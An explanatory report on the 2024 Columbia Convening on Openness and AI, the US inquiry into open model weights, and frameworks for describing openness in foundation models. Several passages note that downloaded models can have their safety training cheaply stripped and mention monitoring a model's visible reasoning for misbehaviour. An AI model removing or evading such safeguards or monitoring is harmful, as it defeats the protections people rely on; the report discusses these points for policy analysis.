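# The Columbia Convening on Openness and AI and Its Openness Framework

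## The February 2024 meeting and the US inquiry into open model weights

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran two meetings in 2024 with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, both called the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI. The first, on 29 February, came three days after a US agency asked the public what, if anything, the government should do about powerful AI models that anyone can download. More than forty people discussed what "open" should mean for artificial intelligence, and Mozilla intended the results partly as material for that inquiry. In May, some of the participants published a framework for describing openness one component at a time. The second meeting, in San Francisco on 19 November, dealt with how openness and safety can support each other.

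### Open weights and the quarrel over them

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on foundation models. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. A model with downloadable weights is called an open-weight model, regardless of what else its developer releases.

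"Open source" is an awkward label for such a release. Source code lets a programmer study, change and rebuild ordinary software, but no single part of an AI model allows all three. A user with only the weights can run and adapt the model but cannot see its training data or retrain it from scratch. A developer can publish any of the code, data, weights and documentation without the others, under a licence that may or may not restrict use.

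The debate over open models in 2023 and 2024 was mostly about the weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control. Users can also remove the safeguards that a developer trained into a model. Researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. But downloadable weights also let academics and small firms study and adapt models they could not afford to train, and let a hospital or a bank run a model without sending its data to anyone.

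By late 2023 the US Commerce Department was considering export controls on models as well as chips. Its under secretary Alan Estevez said publicly that December that he had a team working on the question. Mozilla had already published an open letter that called open, responsible and transparent approaches critical to safety and security, and more than 1,800 people signed it. The signatories agreed on little else, and the convening was partly meant to find out how much more they and their allies could agree on.

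### Who met on 29 February

Ayah Bdeir, for Mozilla, and Camille François, for Columbia, organised the first convening. A subgroup wrote a background document, and a one-day workshop followed. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) lists 44 participants and their affiliations.

Eleven of the 44 had a role at Mozilla or one of its offshoots. Eight came from other companies, with two from Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, and one each from Meta, IBM, GitHub, the chip maker Cerebras, the start-up Waverly and the investor Betaworks. Five worked at research labs outside the big companies (EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI, the Vector Institute and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute). Seven came from policy groups and open source bodies, including the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the AI Now Institute, the Linux Foundation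 and the Open Source Initiative. Four were at universities and three at philanthropic funders or advisers. The other six were two people from the firm that facilitated the day, a lawyer, a consultant, and the heads of the news site The Markup and an organization called Conscience.

The participants held different views on openness. By Mozilla's account, some people in the field favour staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, some care more about openness in parts of the technology other than the model, and some want every part as open as possible. Some value openness for its own sake, others as a means to competition or civil rights. Sarah Myers West of AI Now had argued in a co-written paper that openness alone will not reduce the power of the large technology companies.

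The list included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the groups that worry most about catastrophic misuse. Their absence matters because they had arguments to make, and made them to the government a few weeks later. OpenAI said it had cut off state-backed hackers who were abusing its models, and could not have done so had the weights been public. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the government to have export controls ready for models with dangerous biological abilities, though it did not ask for them to be imposed immediately.

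Participants did agree on the benefits of openness, as the organisers write, but that agreement was easy to reach because nearly everyone in the room built, funded, studied or campaigned for open AI in some form. The meeting could usefully show that such people can settle on a shared vocabulary despite their differences, but not that the case for open weights holds up against its strongest opponents.

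### The inquiry opens

The inquiry began with an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, to consult the public on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined dual-use foundation models as those with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

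NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 26 February 2024. The agency treated openness as a matter of degree, with "gradients" from fully closed to fully open, and acknowledged that the term had no clear definition. It cited a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face for the idea of a gradient, and elsewhere cited a report by Zoë Brammer of the Institute for Security and Technology. Both women attended the convening three days later. NTIA also asked how the security risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, and with those of other software and sources of information.

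At the meeting, participants called for more submissions to NTIA. The first joint product was a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, dated 25 March 2024. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, Mozilla and CDT drafted it. Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed the letter. Six of the organisations had sent people to the convening, and three of the academics (François, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Kevin Klyman of Stanford) had attended. The letter does not mention the meeting.

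Its signatories wanted policy to sustain the benefits of open models, to rest on evidence of the extra risk that open models add, and to address that risk by narrow means, such as enforcing civil rights and fair trade law, before imposing broad limits on weights. They conceded that openness can sometimes make AI risks worse. They argued against export controls by citing the 1990s fight over encryption, when US controls held back online commerce and courts found that source code counts as protected speech. They also asked that the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science have a say in the outcome, alongside those in charge of national security.

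### The policy readout

Two days later, on the closing date for comments, Mozilla published two readouts from the convening. Mozilla's *Readouts from the Columbia Convening on openness and AI* describes one as a technical memorandum for people who build AI systems and the other as a guide for policymakers. Udbhav Tiwari, Mozilla's head of global product policy, wrote the policy guide. Klyman, Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative reviewed it.

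Tiwari (2024), in *Policy Readout*, lists ten benefits of openness, from reproducible research to lower procurement costs, and then goes through the "stack", the layers of components that make up an AI system. For each he sets out what openness would bring and what it might cost. In shortened form:

| Component | Benefits of opening it | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Reproducible and auditable work; independent checks of quality and fairness; cheaper running of models | Exposure of proprietary technology; malicious use of the tools |
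| Datasets | Scrutiny of bias; clearer evaluation; insight into how developers specialise a model | Privacy breaches where the data identify people; spread of harmful content |
| Model weights | New products by other developers; tuning to languages and cultures; independent testing; research into how models work inside | Malicious alteration; unauthorised use and exploitation |
| Documentation | Understanding of design choices; fair comparison of models; foresight about misuse | Leaks of sensitive information; false trust in a system's safety |
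| Distribution (licence, type of release, use restrictions) | Management of legal and ethical risk; scrutiny in stages; a record of permitted uses and of means of redress | Legal and ethical consequences of wide access; strict terms may deter safety research |
| Guardrails (safety filters, system prompts) | Community testing of safety techniques; content moderation that outsiders can audit | Detailed knowledge for attackers; ways around the safeguards |

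The table helps policymakers see that "should AI be open?" is at least six questions, and that the answer for training data may differ from the answer for safety filters. It is weak as a risk assessment, because its two short entries on the drawbacks of open weights don't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or sexual images of real people, the harms that drove the Washington debate.

Tiwari's recommendations fall into three groups. To encourage openness, governments should back community-led standards that define it, reward developers for disclosing their methods and training data, fund open research, update antitrust rules, and widen access to computing power without entrenching the large cloud companies. To handle risk, they should legally require risk assessments for certain AI applications, develop independent audits that eventually become binding, update privacy law, clarify who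 is liable when open source AI does harm, and work towards international standards. The third group, industrial policy, covers public research funding, training, intellectual property law that better supports open licences, and public consultation.

Some of this would require much more regulation than the joint letter called for. But Tiwari takes no position on whether the government should restrict the release of weights, which was the question NTIA had to answer.

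### Marginal risk

The joint letter's second request was about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor, Klyman and others had urged policymakers to focus on marginal risk in a December 2023 Stanford brief. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a six-step procedure for assessing it. Disinformation, one of the joint letter's examples, shows how the procedure would work.

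1. Specify the threat. Say who would do what with the model. Here a propagandist uses it to produce false stories and pictures in bulk.
2. Work out the existing risk without open models. The propagandist already has closed image generators and Photoshop.
3. Work out the existing defences, such as moderation by social media platforms.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk of releasing the weights. The signatories pointed to an argument by Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan that the cost of making disinformation is not what holds such campaigns back. If so, cheaper production adds little.
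5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against whatever the release does add.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to existing research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. They also found that writers who seemed to disagree had often examined different steps of the test, with different assumptions. This gap in the research undermines confident claims that open weights are dangerous, but it does not show that they are safe. For non-consensual intimate images, the same researchers found that open models do increase the risk.

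The method has a weakness if it compares each new release only with what is already available, because a long series of small steps can each pass the test and still add up to a large change. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) partly addresses this by stating that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the government should manage the risks of both.

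### What NTIA concluded

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report on 30 July 2024, two months after the convening's framework paper. The agency adopted marginal risk as its standard and made it stricter. To count, a risk or benefit had to be greater for open weights than for closed ones, and greater for large foundation models than for smaller models or other technology. For restrictions on release, it also had to be one that future models would add beyond those already public, because a ban cannot recall what people have downloaded.

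Few risks clearly met all of these conditions. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, NTIA found in mid-2024 that no current model, open or closed, gave more help than sources on the internet, though it expected that future ones might. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. The best-documented harm in the report was sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, which people were already making with open models. But those image generators had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they fell outside the executive order's definition of dual-use foundation models, and a rule that restricted only such models would not have covered them.

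The agency weighed three courses: restrict weights, monitor and prepare, or accept and promote openness. It chose the second. The evidence, it concluded, was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict weights for the time being and to do three things instead:

- collect evidence, through audits, disclosures and research;
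- evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, keeping track of how far open models lag behind closed ones;
- act if a threshold is crossed, possibly by restricting access to a class of models.

An appendix gives an example in which officials ask how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build it with the model's help, using materials sold by a specialty supplier without legal restrictions, officials could restrict that class of model or the materials.

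NTIA acknowledged two problems with this plan. The government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. And because most research examines models that have already been released, proof of a dangerous capability might come only after the weights were public.

### Did the convening influence the report?

In *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, Mozilla welcomes the NTIA report's decision against restrictions, its treatment of openness as a spectrum and its focus on marginal risk. All three fit what the convening's organisers had argued for, and there is some evidence that the meeting influenced the report.

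*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant et al., 2024) reports that four comments to NTIA, from Mozilla, CDT, Hugging Face and Meta, refer to the convening. All four organizations had people at the meeting, so they were citing an event they took part in. Mozilla (2024) says that its submission highlights key findings from the convening, and the submission starts from the different dimensions of openness across components and stages of development. The passages that NTIA quotes from the other three also sound similar to the convening's ideas. CDT asked for a comparison with closed models, the internet and smaller models that would be harder to control. Meta wanted a marginal risk analysis with the usual two baselines. Hugging Face wrote that flaws and biases are easier to find in systems with open data, weights and evaluation methods.

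The resemblance proves little, though, because the ideas predate the meeting. NTIA's own request for comment already included the gradient of openness and both of the comparisons that define marginal risk. None of the report's 286 endnotes names the convening either. For openness as a spectrum, NTIA cites two papers from 2023 and eight comments, none of them from the four bodies that mentioned the meeting. For marginal risk, it cites 17 comments, including those of Mozilla, CDT and Meta, along with the joint letter and Kapoor's paper. Across the whole report, Mozilla's comment appears in six endnotes, the joint letter in three, and Kapoor's paper in more than a dozen.

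This record supports, at most, an indirect effect. The convening may have helped its participants write better submissions and take consistent positions, and NTIA read and used several of those submissions. But at least 14 other commenters, including Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce, also argued for assessing marginal risk, and the agency would very probably have reached the same framework without the February meeting. If anyone connected with the meeting clearly influenced the report, it was Kapoor and his co-authors, through research they had begun before the meeting.

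On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that led to the inquiry, including its provision for collecting developers' safety test results. NTIA had counted that provision among the first steps towards the evidence it wanted.

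## How the framework describes the openness of an AI system

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* offers a common way to record which parts of an AI system a developer has opened. Its 16 authors, who include Yann LeCun of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, call the framework descriptive. They do not say how much a developer must release for a system to count as open, and they deliberately left out a list of requirements.

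The framework covers systems whose model weights are at least downloadable. It excludes models that people can use only through the developer's servers, even if the developer documents them thoroughly. It is a little odd that downloadable weights are the only requirement for inclusion, since the authors warn against a narrow focus on weights.

The paper rests on four tenets:

1. Openness concerns both the model and the system built around it.
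2. It takes different forms, such as open data, open weights and open science, which need separate names and leave room for different rules.
3. People in the field still have to agree on the benefits and risks of opening each component, and on how to do it.
4. Safety must be a core consideration, and nobody can assess it fully by examining the model alone.

### Data, code and weights

The framework starts with the model itself, which it divides into datasets, code and weights. Appendix I splits these into 17 kinds of component, though few models have all of them.

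The framework lists datasets in the order of training. Pre-training data, often a large snapshot of the web, gives the model its general abilities. Smaller fine-tuning datasets specialise it, for example in dialogue. Preference datasets record which of several outputs people preferred, and developers use them to shape a model's style and its refusals. Developers then use evaluation datasets to test the result. Releasing data lets outsiders look for bias and gaps. For example, researchers could document the hate speech in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers train on, because the archive is public. Appendix I also lists the exact wording of test prompts, because a change in spacing, punctuation or capital letters can alter a model's score.

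Code includes the programs that filter and deduplicate data, the training and fine-tuning code, and the inference code, which runs the finished model to produce answers. With the training code, other people can retrain a model on different data or study which training choices make it memorise more of its data. Open inference software such as vLLM has also made models cheaper to run.

Weights come in several versions. Besides the pretrained weights, a developer may have:

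- checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training;
- fine-tuned weights;
- compressed weights, which need less memory;
- the weights of a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs according to people's preferences and helps to train the main one.

Pretrained weights let other developers adapt a model to new languages and tasks. Researchers can use checkpoints to study how a model changes as it trains.

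Some benefits appear only when a developer releases several components together. The framework's example is the "Chinchilla" law, a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Researchers need the dataset, the model's architecture and checks on data quality to work out such laws.

### The system around the model

A model becomes a system when someone adds what people need to use it. The authors put infrastructure, such as chips and cloud services, below the model and the product above it. A company building a chatbot on an open model might add an interface, a content filter and software that logs usage. If it kept all three secret, users would have a closed product built on an open model. Infrastructure also limits openness, because adapting a large model can require expensive chips. The authors therefore concede that open releases do not necessarily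 reduce the dominance of well-funded labs.

Documentation, licensing and safeguards are attributes that any part of this stack can have. For example, the weights are a component, and their licence is an attribute.

**Documentation** includes descriptions of the data, model cards (summaries of a model's design, intended use and test results) and research papers. The authors suggest that a developer who withholds something can still help by explaining why.

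**Licensing** matters because a file can be public while its legal status is unclear. Appendix I cites research that found more than 70% of popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face had no specified licence. The authors also doubt that software licences suit model weights, which they regard as data.

**Safeguards** range from filters and refusal training to rules on use and staged release.

The authors treat safety as a property of the system because a model lacks the context to recognise much misuse. A model asked to draft a letter from a bank cannot determine whether the user works there or plans to defraud its customers. The surrounding system may be able to identify the user, and its operator can block an account. But this argument also supports the critics of open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and, as the authors acknowledge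 in Appendix II, cheaply undo its safety training.

### What changed between March and May

The framework grew out of *Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024), the technical memorandum that Mozilla published in March. The memorandum grouped the components under artifacts (code, datasets, weights and guardrails), documentation, and distribution (licences, types of release and user policies). The May paper repeats most of the component descriptions almost word for word but rearranges them. It adds the infrastructure and product layers, makes licensing a separate attribute, and groups guardrails, release types and user policies under safeguards.

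Separating the model from the system was an improvement, because an open model and an open product are different things. The new safeguards category is less clear, because an entry could record either how well a developer protects a system or how much of that protection outsiders can inspect. Gated access, which lets only approved users download a model, counts as a safeguard but makes the model less open. Publishing the instructions behind a safety filter makes the system more open but may weaken the filter.

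The May paper also omits a useful diagram of Marda's, which showed levels of access for each component and a "path" linking a developer's choices across them. The diagram showed that some goals depend on several choices at once. For example, reproducing research might require a certain level of access to code, data and weights together. The paper does keep the general point about combined access.

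### Two open models compared

Two releases from 2025 show what the framework can reveal. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, announced its Olmo 3 models on 20 November. Both developers let anyone download the weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive open source licence, and describe their models as open.

The comparison below is this report's own and sorts the two developers' inventories into the paper's categories. The Olmo 3 entries come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B Think* and Ai2's data card *Dolma 3 Pool*. The gpt-oss entries come from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) and *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). "None listed" means that no such release appears in these documents. A token is a word or a fragment of one.

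| Component or attribute | Olmo 3 32B Think | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | The training mix of about 6 trillion tokens, and the larger pool behind it | None listed; a brief description |
| Fine-tuning data | Yes, including examples of step-by-step reasoning | None listed; a brief description |
| Preference data | Yes | None listed |
| Evaluation | Test suite, and a tool that removes test questions from training data | Scores on named benchmarks |
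| Data-processing and training code | Yes, for pre-training and later stages | None listed, apart from the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens |
| Inference code | Support in standard open libraries | Reference code, chat-formatting software and example tools |
| Pretrained weights | Yes | None listed |
| Checkpoints | Yes, from every stage | None listed |
| Fine-tuned weights | A version after each stage of fine-tuning | Final version only |
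| Compressed weights | Instructions for making them | Yes; the download is already compressed |
| Reward model weights | None listed | None listed |
| Infrastructure and product | Public demo; users supply their own hardware | Public demo; users supply their own hardware |
| Documentation | Technical report, model and data cards, training logs | Model card with architecture, computing time and safety tests |
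| Licensing | Apache 2.0 for the models; ODC-By, an open data licence, for the data pool | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy |
| Safeguards | Responsible-use guidelines, a one-line system prompt and a safety test score | Filtered training data, refusal training and tests of malicious fine-tuning |

A hospital that only wants to run a model on its own computers would get much the same freedom from either release. It might well prefer gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. OpenAI reports that the model scored 92.5% without tools on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and Ai2 reports 72.5% for Olmo 3 32B Think, though each developer ran its own test. OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* would hardly restrict the hospital, since it requires users only to obey applicable law.

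The Olmo 3 and gpt-oss-120b releases are very different for a researcher who wants to know how a model came to behave as it does. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 checkpoints from three stages of Olmo 3's training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) relied mainly on Olmo 3's predecessor, because the researchers knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough public checkpoints. Nobody outside OpenAI could do either study on gpt-oss-120b with the files in its release.

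Access to the data also affects whether researchers can trust their results. Many test new training methods on open-weight models whose training data is secret. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this data may contain the test questions, in which case meaningless rewards can seem to improve a model as much as real ones. They were able to check for this problem with Olmo 3. They removed overlaps between the earlier training data and a new dataset for studying these methods, and released both.

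The word "open" alone does not convey all this, although OpenAI does not hide it and uses the term "open-weight" on its help page. The European Open Source AI Index, an outside database, shows the same contrast. Its *GPT OSS* entry has nothing in the fields for training data, training code and datasheets, while its *OLMo* entry links to all of them.

Ai2 does not come out ahead on every row of the table. To imitate an attacker, OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss-120b on specialised biology and cybersecurity data, and concluded that even these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability in either field. Ai2 warns that users can easily prompt its model to produce harmful content.

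OpenAI called its document a model card, not a system card, because other people will build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. It adds that some of these developers will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. This supports the framework's distinction between models and systems. But OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and measured what a hostile user could make the model do, because an attacker with the weights controls the rest of the system. As the authors argue, much everyday misuse depends on context, but dangerous knowledge in the weights is a risk regardless of who builds the product.

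Olmo 3 fits the framework's rows neatly, but this is not independent evidence that they are the right rows, because Nathan Lambert of Ai2 co-wrote both papers and the framework's writers already had the first Olmo release as an example.

### Gaps in the framework

The comparison also shows how much the framework leaves to its users' judgment. It has no weights, thresholds or order of importance. A simple count of components would give OpenAI's tokenizer the same weight as Ai2's 6 trillion tokens of training text. Under the framework, developers can release each component "more or less openly", but it defines no levels of openness, so two people could fill in the table differently for a dataset available only on request.

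The framework also does not specify which components serve which goal. Marda reports that participants at the February meeting asked for a guide that would turn a developer's aims into advice on what to release. The paper that followed two months later contains a chart of possible benefits but repeats the question of which components matter for which use.

Reproducibility shows why the question is hard. The authors ask what minimum a developer must release so that others can repeat its work, and whether repeating only the evaluation requires less. They describe a case in which the ranking of models on a well-known benchmark for toxic language changed when researchers rescored them with newer software. So even a full release of the model may not be enough if the tests keep changing. Cost is another obstacle. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of Olmo 3 Think 32B at about 56 days on 1,024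 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Ai2 has released nearly everything needed to repeat that run, but few academic groups could pay for it. Ai2 also offers smaller samples of the data for cheaper experiments. These may help more people than the full set, but the framework gives no special credit for offering them.

The treatment of risk is the most serious weakness. Appendix I lists what "more openness can" achieve for nearly every component, but rarely mentions a drawback other than privacy. For example, its entry on fine-tuning code covers how open code can help safety researchers, but not how the same tools can remove a model's safeguards. The paper reuses Marda's list without his warning that it covered only benefits and that this did not mean there were no risks. It also omits the drawbacks that Tiwari listed for each component in the policy readout.

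Risks appear in Appendix II, a collection of debates on which the authors mostly take no side. Some researchers think developers should not openly release the most advanced models, and others want outside audits before any release. People also disagree about whether training data counts as part of a model's source code. Some developers compare training to compiling a program, while others reply that people can adapt a model without the original data. Another debate is about whether developers should build safety training into every model they release. Opponents argue that no single set of values is correct for all cultures. The authors do not connect these debates to the individual components, so a reader who looks up weights in Appendix I finds the benefits but not the risks.

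The authors answer most criticism of this kind by saying that description has to come before rules. They want the framework to support later definitions of openness, and Mozilla's *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence* presents it as a tool for analysis "without prescribing". This is a good defence of the missing thresholds, because people who disagree about whether an open model must include its training data can still agree that Olmo 3 includes it and gpt-oss-120b does not. The other gaps are harder to defend this way, since which components someone needs to reproduce a result and what harm a release might do are factual questions that a descriptive framework could have covered.

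### Reasoning models and agents

In 2024 the authors asked how to keep their framework useful for the next generation of AI systems. By late 2026 developers had changed how they train models and how people use them, and the framework accounts for some of these changes better than others.

The framework can describe new architectures and new forms of safeguard. In March 2026, Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, an open model that combines two kinds of neural network, and its parts still fit under data, code and weights. That month, OpenAI published safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts for a separate open-weight safety model and described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Appendix I already has entries for safety prompts and for models that check other models' output.

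Reasoning models fit the framework less well. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers often train them on problems with answers that a program can check, rewarding the model for correct ones. The paper's categories for this part of training, preference datasets and reward models, belong mainly to the older method of learning from people's ratings. Ettinger and colleagues released their problem sets and the code for this training, but a user of the framework would have to file the problems under fine-tuning data or add a row. The framework also has no row for whether users can read the model's reasoning. OpenAI made the full reasoning of gpt-oss visible and avoided directly training that reasoning to look acceptable, so that others could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.

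Agents are harder still, because they act through tools. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web and run Python code, and provided basic software for both. It also warns that the model needs the right message format to perform at its best. In the framework, message formats would come under inference code, while software that coordinates tools belongs to the product layer. An agent's behaviour depends on both, and on its training with particular tools. Some developers release such components openly. In November 2025, for example, Ai2 published DR Tulu, a training recipe and framework for agents that carry out long research tasks.

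The stack is designed for users to adapt to different kinds of model, so they could add rows for agents. Most of those rows would belong in the product layer, the least developed part of the framework. Appendix I has no section on that layer, despite the tenet that openness concerns systems as well as models. A version for agents would need to record at least which tools an agent can use, what it may do without asking, what it remembers between tasks, and whether outsiders can inspect the logs of its actions.

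## How the framework differs from other definitions of open AI

The framework paper sorts earlier work on open AI into three types. Gradients place a release on a scale from closed to open, scoring systems add up points for it, and binary tests classify it as open or not. The Columbia framework fits none of these types because it only describes a release's openness.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* sorts definitions of openness into families only roughly. It lists Kapoor and colleagues' procedure for assessing marginal risk under gradients, although the procedure does not define openness, and the first OLMo release under binary tests, although that release is a model. The families still help to explain why a model can be open under one definition but not under another.

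### Gradients and scores

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders AI systems by how much access outsiders get. Its six-level scale draws on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

1. Fully closed: only the developer can use the system, as with Google's image generator Imagen.
2. Gradual or staged: OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
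3. Hosted: people use the system through a simple interface on the developer's servers, as with ChatGPT.
4. Cloud-based or API: outside programmers can connect their own software to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it, but never hold the weights. GPT-3 started this way.
5. Downloadable: outsiders get the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: every component is public. Solaiman's examples include EleutherAI's GPT-J and BLOOM, a multilingual model from a community of more than 1,000 researchers.

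A regulator can see from this scale that the developer's control ends between levels four and five. But a single scale can't represent a release that is open in one part and closed in another, such as a model behind an API with public training data. Staged release also fits badly because it describes a schedule, not an amount of access. For example, GPT-2 began at level two, but anyone can download it now.

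Scoring schemes rate the parts of an AI system separately. In *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse of Radboud University rated chatbot models as open, partly open or closed on 13 criteria covering the availability of code, data and weights, the documentation, and the means of access. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, from the same year, has 100 indicators, from the labour and computing used to build a model to the policies on its use. It measures disclosure, so a company could score well without making its model available to download.

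A developer can use a scorecard to see what it has yet to publish. A regulator learns much less from the total, because two models with the same total may lack different things. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched an openness index in December 2025 that runs from 0 to 100. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67, but a regulator that cares about training data would have to look up the marks that make up that total. The index also gives 6 points to GPT-5 nano, although OpenAI has not released the model's weights. EleutherAI had a different objection to the Stanford index, arguing that scores encourage people to pursue transparency for its own sake rather than to serve other values such as accountability.

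### The Model Openness Framework as a layer of rules

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) combines a ranking with a pass mark. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate two meanings of "open". Completeness is how many parts of a model the developer releases. Openness is whether the licences let people freely use, change and share those parts. The MOF divides a release into 17 components and three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below it:

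- Class III (Open Model) requires the architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card and data card. Sample outputs are optional.
- Class II (Open Tooling) adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, the evaluation data, and supporting libraries and tools.
- Class I (Open Science) adds a research paper, the training datasets, the data-processing code and checkpoints from during training. Further metadata is optional.

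White and colleagues require code to have a licence that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has approved. For weights, they prefer open data licences but accept software licences such as Apache 2.0. They accept any licence or none for training data, so a model could reach the top class even if nobody else has a clear right to reuse its data. Developers rate their own models with an online tool, and other people can dispute the ratings.

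Appendix III of the framework paper maps the Model Openness Framework (MOF) onto the Columbia diagram, showing where each of 17 MOF items belongs. These are 16 components and an inventory file. (White and colleagues' revised text counts 17 components without the file, because it separates final weights from checkpoints.) The paper calls the MOF a "normative layer" on its descriptive framework. For example, the Columbia diagram includes training code, and the MOF requires developers to release that code under an approved licence to reach Class II. Another organisation could apply different rules to the same diagram.

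The overlay works well for data, code, weights and documentation, but less well for the rest of the system, since none of the MOF's 17 items is a safeguard and the MOF treats deployment scripts and user interfaces as optional. The two schemes can also conflict, because the Columbia framework records an acceptable-use policy as a safeguard, while the MOF disqualifies a release if its licence restricts use.

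### The Open Source AI Definition

The OSI, which has maintained the definition of open source software since 1998, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), a binary test, in October 2024. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, had co-written the framework paper that May, while the OSI was drafting the OSAID. The paper quotes the April draft and notes that the OSI had taken 11 of the MOF's components and attached licensing requirements to them.

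Maffulli's two roles were compatible, and the OSI was open about its position. Its article *OSI participates in Columbia Convening on openness and AI; first readouts available* describes the organisation as "championing a binary approach". Mozilla later took the same side. *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) lists Mozilla among at least 20 organisations that endorsed the OSAID. So some of the people behind the framework had a threshold for openness in mind.

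Under the OSAID, an open source AI system must give everyone four freedoms: to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The Open Source Initiative holds that people can exercise these freedoms only if they have what they need to modify the system, which means:

- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under OSI-approved licences;
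- the parameters, such as weights, under OSI-approved terms;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data information must describe all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. It must also list the publicly available data and the data that third parties supply, with directions for obtaining both. The April draft had listed most of this only as examples. The same requirements apply if a developer releases only weights, so weights released on their own are not "open source weights" in the OSI's sense.

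### The quarrel over training data

The OSAID requires information about the training data but not all of the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. The first is that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the original data. The second is that the law can restrict sharing. Privacy law protects medical records, copyright law may let a developer train on a text but not pass it on, and a work in the public domain in one country may not be in another. A detailed description of patient data at least lets another hospital build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* adds that compulsory sharing would put open source developers at a disadvantage against proprietary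 ones. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, who co-organised the first convening, also defended the rule. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) quotes her as saying that it "goes further than what many proprietary or ostensibly Open Source models do".

Many free software advocates disagree. Kühn (2024) argues in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training sets, and that the OSI compromised because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. Kühn, a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, also thinks the OSI acted too early, because its definition of open source software followed at least twelve years of industry experience with such software, while in 2024 there were only a few AI systems to learn from. But he is not certain that freely licensed public data is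 the only acceptable answer. He wanted the OSI to publish recommendations first and define open source AI later.

A year later, two early critics, Amanda Brock of OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition, told FOSS Force (2025) that they had not changed their minds. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, had a different complaint, telling ITPro in *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* that the OSI should help define a spectrum instead of one standard for everybody.

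The OSI has the better argument about hospitals, since requiring all the data would shut open source out of fields where sharing it is illegal. But its definition is hard to enforce, because outsiders can hardly check a description of data they cannot see, and the OSI says it will not review individual AI systems. The OSI also says in its answers that developers must share any training data that is legally open, but the definition requires only a list of public data and where to get it.

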